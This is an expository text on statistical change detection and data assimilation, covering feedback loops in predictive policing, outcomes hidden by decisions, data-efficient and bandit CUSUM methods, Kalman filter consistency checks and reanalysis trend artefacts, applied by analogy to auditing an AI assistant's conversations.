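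### Patrols that return to where they found crime

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop in software that uses crime records to decide where police should patrol. Officers discover some crimes themselves, which they can do only in places they visit, and residents report others.

The simplest version of their model has only discovered crimes, and one officer who visits either region A or region B each day. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day has three steps:

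1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the region of that colour, and put the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ_A in region A, or λ_B in region B.
3. After a discovery, add another ball of the same colour.

The aim is to assign patrols in proportion to crime, so a region with 60% of the crime gets 60% of the patrols. The urn does not achieve this even when both regions have the same crime rate. In that case, the share of red balls settles at a random value, whose distribution depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With three red balls and one black, region A ends up with most of the patrols seven times in eight.

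If the rates differ, the region with more crime eventually gets every patrol. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When a new ball enters the urn, the chance that it is black is

0.11 n_B / (0.10 n_A + 0.11 n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the current numbers of balls. This is always slightly higher than the current share of black balls, so that share drifts upwards and nothing stops it before 100%. Region A still has nearly half of the crime, but the officer no longer goes there, and would not discover a later rise.

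That result concerns the very long run. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, region B's share typically reaches two thirds only after hundreds of thousands of discovered crimes. The loop runs much faster when old records expire, as they often do in real systems, because the urn then holds fewer balls and each new one changes the shares more. A monitor that uses only the last few months of findings is therefore more exposed to the loop than one that keeps everything.

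Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days of patrols in Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use from an earlier study by Kristian Lum and William Isaac. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. They compared the region that had the most recorded incidents with the region that had the second most, and then with a region chosen at random:

| | Top region and second region | Top region and random region |
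|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Correct share of patrols for the top region | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Share in the simulation, discovered crimes only | 100% | 100% |

They report similar results without the disappearing balls, although the share would then approach 100% far more slowly.

### What reports change, and how to correct the loop

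Reports from residents weaken the loop, because they arrive from both regions wherever the officer goes. Let w_d be the weight of discovered crimes and w_r the weight of reported ones. If both kinds reflect the true rates, the long-run share x of patrols in region A satisfies

x = (w_d λ_A x + w_r λ_A) / (w_d [λ_A x + λ_B (1 − x)] + w_r [λ_A + λ_B])

The numerator is the average number of red balls added per day, and the denominator is the average number of balls of any color added per day. With equal weights and the Oakland rates, the top region gets 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%, or 65.9% instead of 61.0%. These errors are much smaller than before, but more data will not remove them.

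The equation also assumes that residents report crime consistently. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and by type of crime, in which case their correction may fail. The assistant's equivalent of a resident's report is a user's flag. Flags can keep a topic from disappearing from the reviewers' records, but they are uneven in the same way.

The correction adds one draw to the third step. After a discovery, somebody draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball for the discovery only if the two differ in colour. If 90% of the balls are red, the officer visits A on 90% of days, but only 10% of the discoveries there enter the record. The chance of adding a red ball on a given day is 0.9 × λ_A × 0.1, and the chance of adding a black one is 0.1 × λ_B × 0.9. Both products contain 0.9 and 0.1, which cancel, so the two colours enter the urn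 in the ratio of the true rates. In the simulations, the corrected urns appeared to converge to the correct shares.

The same filter works on software that nobody can modify, because it changes only the input. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial system, in 300 simulated year-long runs. With the filter, the share of patrols was still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value, whereas without it the share varied wildly from run to run.

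The filter wastes data. If the two rates are equal and 90% of patrols go to A, it discards 82% of all discoveries. Inverse-probability weighting corrects the same bias and keeps them all. The assistant's reviewers can use a simpler method because they know how many conversations they read. They can divide the number of problems found by the number of conversations read. If they find nine problems in 180 conversations about doses and one in 20 about tax, the rate is 5% for both, though the counts alone would make doses look nine times worse.

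### Outcomes that a refusal hides

Ensign and colleagues note that hiring and lending have the same problem. Lenders, for example, have the selective labels described earlier, because they see repayments only on the loans they grant. This matters for change detection because only some of a system's mistakes can be observed.

Computer scientists call a simple form of this the apple tasting problem, a name that David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long introduced in the 1990s. A worker watches apples pass on a conveyor belt and wants to remove the bad ones. Tasting an apple shows whether it is bad but also makes it unsellable. The worker finds out about every good apple wasted by tasting, but cannot tell from the belt whether an untasted apple was bad.

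Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a credit score below 600, because 30% of such applicants used to default. If defaults become more common above 600, the lender will see it in its own records within months, but those records will look the same as before if the economy improves and the default rate below 600 falls to 5%. The lender will then keep refusing people who would have repaid, even with millions of observations and an excellent change detector.

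The assistant's developer can make the same mistake. For example, the developer might block all answers about children's doses after a test in which 30% were wrong. A later update might make nearly all of those answers correct, but the logs would contain only refusals.

### An alert that changes the outcome it predicts

In medicine, a prediction can change the outcome rather than hide it. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a hospital system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When the system warns of high risk, doctors are more likely to give antibiotics early, and some patients then avoid the predicted shock.

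Suppose the system correctly estimates that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of shock without treatment. Doctors treat 800 of them, which halves their risk. Shock then occurs in 160 treated and 80 untreated patients, or 24% of the total. A monitor that compares 24% with 40% would report that the system overestimates risk. If doctors come to trust the alerts and treat 950 patients, the figure falls to 21%, and the system appears to get worse even though its predictions are still correct.

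Monitoring only untreated patients avoids outcomes that treatment has altered. But these patients mostly have low predicted risks, so measures such as the overall error rate will differ from those for the whole population, and will shift as doctors' habits change. Weighting patients using their estimated chance of treatment could correct for this in principle, but Feng and colleagues doubt that it works well here, because that chance depends on how much doctors trust the system, and their trust changes over time.

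They propose comparing predictions with outcomes separately at each level of predicted risk. The untreated patients are then sufficient for detecting a change if either of two conditions holds:

- Conditional exchangeability: among patients with the same prediction, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This is ignorable selection under another name, and the analyst can extend it to patients who also share other recorded features.
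- Time-constant selection bias: doctors may use information that nobody recorded, but at each level of predicted risk this distorts the untreated patients' average outcome by the same amount throughout.

Under time-constant bias, the monitor measures changes in risk correctly even though its estimate of the level is wrong. Suppose doctors also treat the patients who look worst, and only 30% of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40% then go into shock. If the true risk rises to 50% and the gap stays at ten points, the untreated rate rises to 40%, so the monitor correctly measures a ten-point increase. The assumption resembles the constant δ used for flags, but it fixes a difference in risk instead of a ratio of odds. The two nearly agree in this example, where a constant δ would give 39%, but they diverge for rare outcomes. If the true risk fell to 8%, a ten-point gap would be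 impossible.

Feng and colleagues simulated doctors who ignored the system's predictions and doctors who relied on them heavily, treating nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. Heavy reliance substantially delayed the alarm when risks shifted most among high-risk patients, because doctors had treated nearly all the patients who would have revealed the problem. It had little effect on the time to an alarm when risks shifted most among both the highest-risk and the lowest-risk patients.

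In another simulation, the assumption of constant bias failed just when the risks changed, in a way that masked the change, and the chance of detection fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely, because doctors would need to know exactly when the system began to fail. It seems more likely if one event, such as an epidemic, changes both the patients and the way doctors treat them.

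Their one real case shows how this could happen. Feng and colleagues trained a model on records from a San Francisco hospital to predict nausea after surgery, then simulated monitoring it from December 2019, counting patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs. The alarm came in late 2020, after evidence had begun to accumulate in May. They offer several explanations, including a different mix of patients during the pandemic and the effects of the virus itself. They also mention that the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. This changed who went untreated, so the alarm may partly reflect the selection process. They assumed conditional exchangeability, which cannot be confirmed from the outcomes of untreated patients. They also allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, which is high.

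### Reading less when the evidence is reassuring

A monitor that must choose its observations can at least choose them by a rule whose effects it can calculate. The ordinary CUSUM reads every observation, even during long quiet periods. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, proposed a version called DE-CuSum that skips some of them. Where CUSUM would reset a negative sum to zero, DE-CuSum keeps the deficit and uses it to decide how long to stop reading:

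1. While the sum is zero or more, read the next observation and add its log likelihood ratio.
2. If the sum falls below zero, stop reading, and add a fixed amount μ for each observation that passes unread.
3. When the sum gets back to zero, set it to exactly zero and resume reading.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds the threshold.

More reassuring observations lead to a deeper deficit and a longer pause. The analyst can also set a limit h on the deficit, so that no pause lasts longer than about h/μ + 1 observations. Without this limit, an extremely reassuring observation just before a change could keep the monitor paused for a very long time.

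For the assistant, a dose conversation again adds 0.693 to the sum and any other subtracts 0.0206. With μ at 0.0069 and the sum at zero, a reviewer reads one audited conversation, finds that it is not about doses, and skips the next three. The reviewer repeats this until a dose conversation turns up, and then has to read at least 34 conversations in a row, and about 110 on average, before the sum is negative again.

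Banerjee and Veeravalli give an approximate formula for the fraction of observations that the monitor reads before a change:

μ / (μ + D₀)

D₀ is the average amount that an observation subtracts from the sum when nothing has changed. Here it is 0.0063, so the reviewer reads about 52% of the audit. In one of their simulations, the formula gave 26% and the true figure was 24.8%.

The selection depends on what the reviewer has already read, not on what the next conversation contains. Each likelihood ratio therefore remains valid, as long as the audited conversations are independent and in random order. If one user's conversations were grouped together, a dose question would tend to be followed by more dose questions, and the calculation would be wrong.

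DE-CuSum cannot raise false alarms more often than CUSUM with the same threshold, since its sum is never higher. Banerjee and Veeravalli also prove that it detects a change later than CUSUM by at most a constant, however strict the threshold. When they simulated a rise of three quarters of a standard deviation, the extra delay was small if the monitor read half of the observations, and about six observation periods if it read a quarter.

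Tossing a coin to decide whether to read each observation is much less efficient, because it skips observations just as often when evidence is building up as at other times. Reading half of the observations at random roughly doubles the delay when false alarms must be very rare. Banerjee and Veeravalli found that DE-CuSum performed considerably better. For the assistant, suppose the developer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 audited conversations, counting both read and unread ones. A rough calculation gives an average delay after a doubling of about 410 conversations if reviewers read all of them, 470 with DE-CuSum, and 650 if reviewers skip as many as with DE-CuSum but choose them by coin toss.

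### Reading one sensor at a time

DE-CuSum determines when to observe, but not where. If a security camera can point in only one direction at a time, its operator must choose where to aim it. A reviewer who can read about only one topic at a time faces the same kind of choice. Researchers call these bandit problems, after a gambler choosing among slot machines who sees only the chosen machine's payout.

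Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama (2021), in *Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection*, showed how fast any such monitor can be. Let α be the permitted probability of a false alarm within a set period, and let D_a be the average evidence that one reading of sensor a provides after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). When false alarms are very rare, the average delay is at least about

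ln(1/α) / (largest D_a)

This is the delay of an oracle that knows in advance which sensor is most informative and reads only that one. If only one of ten sensors has changed, reading them in rotation gives a tenth of the evidence per reading, so detection takes ten times as long.

Nobody knows the best sensor beforehand, so their method, ε-GCD, spends a small fraction ε of its readings on exploration. At each step it does the following:

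1. With probability ε, read a sensor at random. Use only these readings to update a separate CUSUM for each possible change, such as "sensor 3 has risen".
2. Otherwise, find the possible change with the highest exploration CUSUM, and read the sensor that would be most informative if that change had happened.
3. Use the readings from step 2 to decide whether to raise an alarm.

The upper bound on the delay has two parts. The first is the oracle's delay multiplied by a constant and by 1/(1 − ε), which accounts for the readings spent on exploration. The second bounds the time needed to find the right sensor and grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ for small ε. A monitor that rarely explores may therefore take a very long time to locate the change, although Gopalan and colleagues say that a finer analysis could improve the second part.

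They simulated a change at one unknown location:

| Locations | Oracle | ε-GCD | Random choice of location |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 112 | 306 |
| 15 | 31 | 158 | 460 |
| 20 | 31 | 196 | 616 |
| 25 | 31 | 253 | 764 |

(The paper labels these figures as stopping times, but they must be delays, because the change came at step 40.) Exploring and then concentrating was about three times as fast as choosing at random, but it took four to eight times as long as the oracle, so most of the delay came from finding the location.

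*Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) disputes that ε-GCD is optimal, citing a proof that its worst-case delay can grow with the time before the change. The disagreement may come partly from how each paper defines delay. Gopalan and colleagues average over what happened before the change, while Huang and colleagues assume the most misleading history possible, in which the CUSUM for a wrong location is already very large.

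Their own method, UCB-CuSum, uses upper confidence bounds. For each sensor it calculates

average log likelihood ratio + √(4v ln W / N)

where N is the number of times the monitor has read that sensor recently, v measures how variable the ratios are, and W is the length of an interval. The monitor reads the sensor with the highest total and adds each result to a single CUSUM. A sensor can rank highest because its readings suggest a change or because the monitor has hardly read it.

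After W readings, the monitor discards the averages and counts but keeps the CUSUM. Without these restarts, it would mostly read whichever sensor looked best before the change. A restart also forces it to read every sensor at least once. Huang and colleagues prove that as false alarms become rarer, the worst-case delay approaches the oracle's.

In experiments on choosing which of ten channels to read, three channels changed, two by 0.1 and one by 1. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, the large change provides 100 times as much evidence per reading as either small one. A greedy rule that stays on a channel until the channel's cumulative sum of evidence for a change becomes negative or raises an alarm did worst, because it could get stuck on a channel with a small change. Reading the channels in rotation did better, and UCB-CuSum detected the change fastest.

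Both methods require the analyst to specify in advance what a change would look like at each sensor. This is realistic for the assistant's count of dose questions, but not for a failure nobody has imagined. Huang and colleagues also tested a variant that estimates the distributions as it goes. It clearly outperformed rotation in simulations, but they have not yet proved anything about its delay.

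### A minimum for neglected topics

The developer can apply the main lesson of these methods without their mathematics by reserving some readings for topics that currently look unimportant. Suppose the reviewers set aside ten of their 200 weekly readings for five neglected topics. Each week they read two random conversations from each topic, which gives them ten per topic after five weeks.

Suppose that in one of these topics the share of conversations with a bad answer has risen from 2% to 20%. The chance that the ten readings include at least one is

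1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

If nothing has changed, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Reviewers who chose what to read based on their past findings might never have read a conversation on that topic, in which case their chance would have been zero.

Reviewers should respond to a single bad answer by reading more before they raise an alarm, because with five topics there is a 64% chance of at least one bad answer within five weeks even if nothing has changed. They can read 40 more random conversations from that topic and raise an alarm if four or more contain bad answers. This raises an alarm 97% of the time if the topic's rate of bad answers is 20%, and 0.8% of the time if it is still 2%. When nothing has changed, these follow-ups take about 37 of the 1,000 readings in five weeks.

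The minimum uses 5% of the reviewers' time, so changes in everything else they monitor take about 5% longer to detect. It protects only against large failures. If the rate of bad answers rises from 2% to 4%, ten readings have a 34% chance of including at least one bad answer. Ten readings without one are compatible with a rate as high as 26%.

A new kind of failure may not belong to any of the listed topics, so one of the five should be "everything the topic classifier could not place". Reviewers must choose the two conversations within each topic at random. If they pick the most interesting ones, they will again be reading what they have learned from past experience to look for.

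### When exploration does harm

Reading an extra conversation takes a few minutes and exposes no user to a worse answer, but it intrudes on privacy. Consent settings or a hospital's contract may also forbid it. Those restrictions still apply when conversations are chosen at random, so the developer has to either report that it cannot monitor the restricted conversations or ask the hospital to run the audit itself.

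Exploration has more serious consequences when the monitor must change a decision to see its result. Suppose the lender grants 20 loans at random to applicants below 600. Two or fewer defaults would be strong evidence of improvement, because that outcome has a 92% chance if the default rate has fallen to 5% and under a 4% chance if it is still 30%. But if the rate is still 30%, about six borrowers will be left with debts they cannot pay, and the lender will lose money. Responsible lending rules may also prohibit loans that the lender expects to fail.

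Withholding antibiotics from a random group of hospital patients who probably have sepsis would reveal how accurate the alerts are, but some of the patients could die, and no gain in detection speed would justify that. Feng and colleagues mention a milder proposal, which is to randomly withhold the system's recommendation for some patients where this is ethical. Doctors would still examine and treat these patients as they would without the system. Even this is hard to defend if the hospital already has good evidence that the alerts save lives.

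Randomising does the least harm where the decision was already close. A lender can randomise among applicants who score just below the cutoff of 600, and a hospital among patients for whom doctors see equally good reasons to treat and to wait. But the results then apply only near the boundary. A fall in defaults at a score of 590 does not show that defaults also fell at 450, and doctors still learn nothing about the highest-risk patients, for whom overreliance on a system can hide the most.

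Unlike the lender and the hospital, the assistant's developer can have the assistant draft an answer even when it refuses a question about a child's dose. The developer can keep these drafts from users and send a random sample to a pharmacist. Where consent allows this, the developer can learn whether the refusals are still necessary without giving anyone a wrong dose. But the drafts cannot show what a parent would have done with the answer.

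## Combining forecasts with sparse observations: data assimilation

A week's audit of 200 conversations gives only a rough estimate of the dose share, but the developer also has last week's share, which is a good guide to this week's. Weather services combine these two kinds of evidence several times a day. To forecast the weather, they need an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody has measured it. They use a method called data assimilation, in which they start from an earlier forecast for the present moment and correct it with new observations.

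According to *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (Carrassi, Bocquet and colleagues, 2017), a weather model typically describes the atmosphere with about a billion numbers, and a forecasting service usually has three to six hours to estimate them from about ten million observations. With so few observations, Carrassi and colleagues write, "the model is paramount". It carries information from places with instruments to places without them, so a storm that stations measured on land yesterday is still in the forecast when it reaches the open sea.

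### One step of the cycle

The basic version of the method is the Kalman filter. For a single quantity, it has four steps:

1. Apply the model M to the last estimate x_a to get the forecast, x_f = M·x_a. The forecast's error variance is P_f = M²·P_a + Q, where P_a is the variance of the last estimate and Q is the variance that the model's own errors add.
2. Subtract the forecast from the new observation y. The difference, y − x_f, is the innovation.
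3. Calculate the gain, K = P_f / (P_f + R), where R is the error variance of the observation.
4. Correct the forecast: x_a = x_f + K·(y − x_f). The variance of the new estimate is P_a = (1 − K)·P_f.

The gain is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to the forecast. It is close to one if the forecast is much less certain than the observation, and close to zero if the forecast is much more certain. If the model is linear and all the errors are normal, unbiased and independent, no other estimate has a smaller error variance than the filter's.

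By analogy, the developer can treat the dose share as the quantity and the audit as the observation. The simplest forecast is that this week's share equals last week's, so M is 1. Suppose the forecast is 2.0% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, which makes P_f 0.09. At a share of 2%, a random sample of 200 has a variance of 2 × 98 / 200, or 0.98. The gain is then

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.98) = 0.084

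Reviewers find eight dose conversations, or 4% of the sample. The innovation is two points, and the filter adds 8.4% of it to the forecast, so the new estimate is 2.17%. The standard deviation falls slightly, to 0.29 points. If the true share typically drifts by about 0.09 points a week, the uncertainty will grow back to 0.3 points by the next audit, and the gain will stay at 0.084.

Such a low gain makes the estimate steady but slow to respond. If the share had really doubled from 2% to 4%, the estimate would take about eight weeks to reach 3%, whereas the CUSUM described earlier raises an alarm after just over two weeks on average. To detect a change, the developer should look at the innovations as well as the estimate.

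### Testing the innovations

If the assumptions are right, the innovation has an average of zero and a variance of P_f + R. The squared standardised innovation is

Z = (y − x_f)² / (P_f + R)

and for a single quantity it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Its average is 1, and it exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. An analyst can run this check as the data arrive, without ever knowing the true state, as Piché (2016), in *Online tests of Kalman filter consistency*, points out.

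For the audit with eight dose conversations, Z is 4/1.07, or 3.74, which is just under the limit. A second week with eight would add 3.14. The total of 6.9 would exceed 5.99, the 5% limit for the sum of two values. (The limits are only approximate here, because small counts are not normally distributed. In a single week, only nine or more dose conversations exceed 3.84, so the false alarm rate is between 2% and 3%.)

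Over many weeks, Z should average close to 1. Analysts usually take a higher average to mean that the filter's uncertainty estimate is too small, and a lower one to mean that it is too large. This interpretation requires the average to include every innovation, however far the observation is from the forecast. Radar tracking systems normally violate this condition through gating, which discards observations far from the forecast as probable errors.

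*Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates the effect. Discarding the largest values of Z lowers the average of the rest, even if the filter is perfectly specified. With a limit of 3.84, the average falls from 1 to 0.76. If several observations remain, some systems keep only the one nearest to the forecast, which lowers the average further. With two observations and no limit, this choice alone would lower the average to 0.36.

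Gating can hide a faulty filter. Suppose a manager at the assistant's developer rejects every audit with Z above 3.84 as a labelling mistake. If the innovations have twice the variance that the filter assumes, the remaining values of Z will average 0.99, and the filter will appear correct. To fix this, Or divides that average by the one a correct filter would have after gating. Here the result is 0.99/0.76, or 1.3, whereas a correct filter would give about 1.

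The error can also grow in systems that adjust R automatically until the average of Z is 1. If they use only accepted observations, they set R too low, which narrows the gate and leads them to reject more valid observations. In Or's tracking simulation, this tuning settled on the wrong noise level, while the corrected version stayed close to the true one.

Even with every observation included, we cannot tell from a run of large innovations whether the forecast or the observations are wrong. The true state cancels out of the innovation, leaving the observation's error minus the forecast's error. If audits come out one point above the forecast for months, the forecast may be a point too low, or reviewers may be counting conversations that do not concern doses. Talagrand's *Objective Validation and Evaluation of Data Assimilation* shows that using innovation statistics to decide between such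 explanations requires an independent assumption, which the innovations cannot confirm.

Meteorologists can reasonably assume that the errors of weather balloons in different places are unrelated, because the balloons carry separate instruments. If the innovations at neighbouring sites tend to be high or low together, forecast errors must be the cause. Researchers used this reasoning to separate forecast error from observation error, and found that a six-hour forecast was typically about as accurate as an observation. The developer cannot assume that two reviewers' errors are unrelated, because reviewers who follow the same guidelines may make the same mistakes.

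### When the forecast is too confident

The filter cannot measure P_f and R directly, so the analyst has to supply the variances that determine them. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect of getting these variances wrong, using a simulated quantity that changes slowly and is observed at every step. With the correct variances, 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time. Setting both variances too low by the same factor did not change the estimates, because the gain depends only on the ratio of the variances, but it made the intervals so narrow that they contained the true value only 36% of the time.

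Setting only Q too low also distorts the estimate. Suppose the developer sets Q to zero, assuming that the dose share never changes. Every audit then reduces the forecast's variance, and nothing increases it again. After a year, the standard deviation has fallen from 0.3 to 0.12 points and the gain to 1.6%. If the share then doubles to 4%, the estimate reaches only about 2.3% after ten weeks and about 2.9% after a year. By then the stated standard deviation is 0.09 points, although the estimate is more than a point too low.

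In this failure, called filter divergence, the filter gives new observations so little weight that they can no longer correct the forecast. A developer who watches only the estimate will miss the change, but the check on the innovations detects it easily. In the first ten weeks after the doubling, the values of Z would add up to about 54 on average, compared with a 5% limit of 18.3.

Weather services usually estimate P_f by running a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, called an ensemble, and measuring how far they spread apart. A small ensemble tends to underestimate this variance, which can cause divergence. The usual remedy is covariance inflation, which multiplies P_f by a number slightly above one at every step. *Data assimilation for networks of coupled oscillators* (2023) used a factor of 1.001.

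An inflation factor that works for one system may be useless for another. In a chaotic system like the atmosphere, small errors grow between observations, so the forecast's variance increases even without inflation. The developer's forecast repeats last week's share, so it doesn't make errors grow. With Q at zero and a factor of 1.001, the gain would eventually settle at 0.001. To keep it at 0.084, the developer would have to inflate the variance by about 9% a week.

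Choosing Q and R from the data is hard because the size of a single innovation depends on both. Tandeo and colleagues describe methods that also compare successive innovations, because forecast errors tend to persist from one step to the next, whereas chance errors in the observations do not. After the doubling, for example, the overconfident filter's innovations would be mostly positive for months. But a change in the reviewers' guidelines would have the same effect, and these methods assume the observations are unbiased.

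### A trend that appeared when satellites did

Climate researchers use data assimilation to reconstruct past states of the atmosphere. A reanalysis runs one modern assimilation system over decades of old observations to produce complete maps of the atmosphere, spaced a few hours apart. The model and method stay the same throughout, but the observations change, so a trend in the maps may come from the observations rather than the climate. The largest change came in the 1970s, when satellites began to cover oceans and southern regions that had few weather balloons.

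Bengtsson, Hagemann and Hodges (2004), in *Can climate trends be calculated from reanalysis data?*, examined total water vapour in ERA-40, a reanalysis from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Meteorologists express total water vapour as the depth of liquid water it would form if it all condensed. The global average is about 25 millimetres. In ERA-40 it rose by 0.41 millimetres per decade from 1958 to 2001.

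Bengtsson and colleagues had physical reasons to doubt this. Warm air can hold more water, and if relative humidity stays constant, water vapour should increase by about 6% for each degree of warming. In ERA-40, it increased by about 12% per degree from 1979 to 2001. They also ran a climate model with observed sea temperatures but no atmospheric observations. The model warmed more than ERA-40 over nearly the same years, but its water vapour rose less, by 0.25 to 0.29 millimetres per decade compared with 0.36 in ERA-40.

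To measure the effect of the satellites, they repeated the assimilation without any satellite data for three recent seasons (the northern winters of 1990/91 and 2000/01 and the summer of 2000). In this version, the atmosphere contained 1.1 millimetres less water vapour on average, or about 4%. The weather was the same in both runs, so only the difference in observations could have caused the gap.

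Their explanation is that the model was too dry. Where observations were sparse, the estimates stayed close to the model, so they were too dry too. Satellite data reduced the model's influence on the estimates, and with it the error, so the atmosphere seemed to become moister. Temperature also seemed to rise, because the model was too cold. Bengtsson and colleagues corrected the record by raising the values for 1958–1972, using the differences found in the experiment, and leaving out 1972–1978, when an early satellite instrument had distorted the data.

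| | Water vapour, mm per decade | Lower-atmosphere temperature, °C per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–2001, as in ERA-40 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 1958–2001, corrected | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 1979–2001, as in ERA-40 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

More than half of the water-vapour trend therefore came from changes in the observing system. The corrected figure is rough. Raising every early year by the full 1.1 millimetres would lower the slope of a straight-line fit by about 0.35 millimetres per decade rather than 0.25, which would leave almost no trend.

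A comparison with ground stations supports the explanation. The stations can measure water vapour independently because it delays the signals they receive from GPS satellites. Bengtsson and colleagues compared both versions with 160 stations in July 2000 and January 2001. Over the tropical Indian and Pacific Oceans, ERA-40 was within 1% of the station readings, while the version without satellites was 9% to 10% too dry. In Europe, which has many balloons, both versions were within 2%. As expected, the error was large where observations were sparse. But there were too few stations to calculate a global average, and none of the readings date from before 1979.

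The evidence on wind is more mixed. In ERA-40, the total energy of the winds jumps in 1979, with no significant trend before or after. Bengtsson and colleagues say that leaving out satellite data lowers it by about 4%, enough to explain the jump. But in their experiment the reduction was 4% in the first winter, 2% in the second, and zero in the summer. The timing of the jump, in the year the global observing system began, is stronger evidence for their explanation than the experiment is.

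They called their study very preliminary. They applied differences from three seasons around 1990 and 2000 to the years before 1973, when the balloons and ground stations were also different. A different model would have had different biases and needed a different correction. They concluded that ERA-40 in its existing form was unsuitable for calculating long-term trends.

An artificial trend can also arise when coverage stays the same. In 1997, the processing of the satellite measurements used in ERA-40 improved. *Erroneous arctic temperature trends in the ERA-40 reanalysis* (Screen and Simmonds, 2011) traced a sudden jump in Arctic temperatures to this change and found that it greatly exaggerated the region's warming. The trend became less accurate because the data from earlier years had not received the same improvement.

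### The same artefact in an audit

A few lines of arithmetic reproduce the effect. Suppose the true dose share is 2% every week, but the developer's forecast comes from a model trained on an older version of the assistant. It predicts 1% every week, whatever the last audit found. The developer still assumes a standard deviation of 0.3 points for the forecast and combines it with a random audit. On average, the estimate is

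1 + K × (2 − 1)

and K depends on the number of conversations in the audit:

| Conversations in the audit | Gain | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.084 | 1.08% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 1.19% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 1.31% |
| 2,000 | 0.48 | 1.48% |

If the developer hires more reviewers and the audit grows from 200 to 2,000 conversations, the estimated share rises by more than a third, even though users are asking the same questions as before, the reviewers make no mistakes, and every sample is random. The estimate rises because, with more observations, the filter gives less weight to a wrong forecast.

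The artefact arises only if the forecast is wrong in the same way every week. If each forecast started from the last estimate, as in the earlier example, the audits would gradually raise the forecast to 2% and the error would disappear. Weather models do start from the last estimate, but a biased model drifts back towards its own climate between observations.

The developer can copy the experiment of Bengtsson and colleagues by withholding data. For each week with 2,000 audited conversations, the developer draws 200 at random and repeats the calculation with only those. The average estimate is again 1.08%, which shows that the larger audit caused the rise. Adding the 0.40-point difference to the earlier weeks flattens the series.

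However, the series is then flat at 1.48%, below the true share of 2%. Withholding data shows how the observations affect the trend but does not correct the level. Bengtsson and colleagues likewise thought the full ERA-40 might still be somewhat too dry.

Correcting the level requires an estimate of the forecast's bias, which can be calculated from the filter's corrections. If the observations are unbiased, the average correction equals the gain times the forecast's error, so dividing the average correction by the gain gives the error. With 200 conversations, the average correction is 0.084 points and the gain is 0.084, which gives an error of one point. With 2,000 conversations, both numbers rise to 0.48, so the estimated error is still one point. Even a year of small audits determines the error only to within about 0.3 points, and the estimate would also be wrong if the reviewers consistently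 overcounted.

The correction is more complicated for full weather models, which have millions of interacting variables. *Minimizing Reanalysis Jumps Due to New Observing Systems*, a dissertation, compared the corrections in a NASA reanalysis with those in a version that left out one satellite instrument. It added the average difference between them to the forecast model in the version without the instrument. Almost every variable improved, including rainfall, which is hard to estimate. But the two versions had diverged over the two years compared, so the difference also included the accumulated effects of earlier observations.

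The dissertation therefore tried a second method on a simpler model. Every six hours, both versions started from the same forecast, so the difference between their corrections reflected only the newest observations. This reduced the jumps much more effectively. In *Capturing trends and low-frequency variations in reanalyses*, Simmons (2006) argues that every major new reanalysis should include experiments that withhold data, so that users know how far its results depend on the observing system.

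### How far the analogy holds

These methods come from work on weather, climate and the tracking of moving objects. None of the studies above involved monitoring an AI system, so applying them to the assistant is an analogy. The analogy is weakest for the forecast and the choice of what to observe, the two things data assimilation depends on most.

Weather forecasts rely on physical laws, which can also be used to check the result. Simmons describes one such check for ERA-40. Surface pressure measures the weight of the air, and subtracting the weight of the water vapour leaves the weight of dry air, which should hardly change. In ERA-40 it varies much more before 1979 than afterwards, which reveals errors in the early years without any more observations. No comparable law determines how many carers ask about paracetamol. The developer can forecast that next week will resemble this week, but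 that forecast fails when the environment changes, which is when the developer most needs it.

A forecast model can work without explicit physical laws. Adrian, Sanz-Alonso and Willett (2024), in *Data Assimilation with Machine Learning Surrogate Models*, used FourCastNet, a neural network that learned to predict weather from past data. Its forecasts become inaccurate over long periods, but correcting them every six hours with measurements from at most about 1.5% of locations kept the estimates accurate throughout 2023. They also proved that the estimates stay accurate if the learned model is accurate over one step and the observations are sufficient to keep a filter with a perfect model accurate.

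The developer's audit covers 0.4% of conversations, which is within the range that Adrian and colleagues tested. But their observations came from a regular grid, and the weather at one grid point is a good guide to the weather nearby. Reading one conversation reveals much less about the unread ones. FourCastNet was also trained on almost four decades of ERA5, a later reanalysis that combined observations with a physical model, and the test measurements were ERA5 values with a little noise added. An assistant has a much shorter history, and each update may make part of it obsolete. Even for the atmosphere, *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (Bach, Baptista and colleagues, 2024) describes purely data-driven assimilation as less established than methods that combine models and data.

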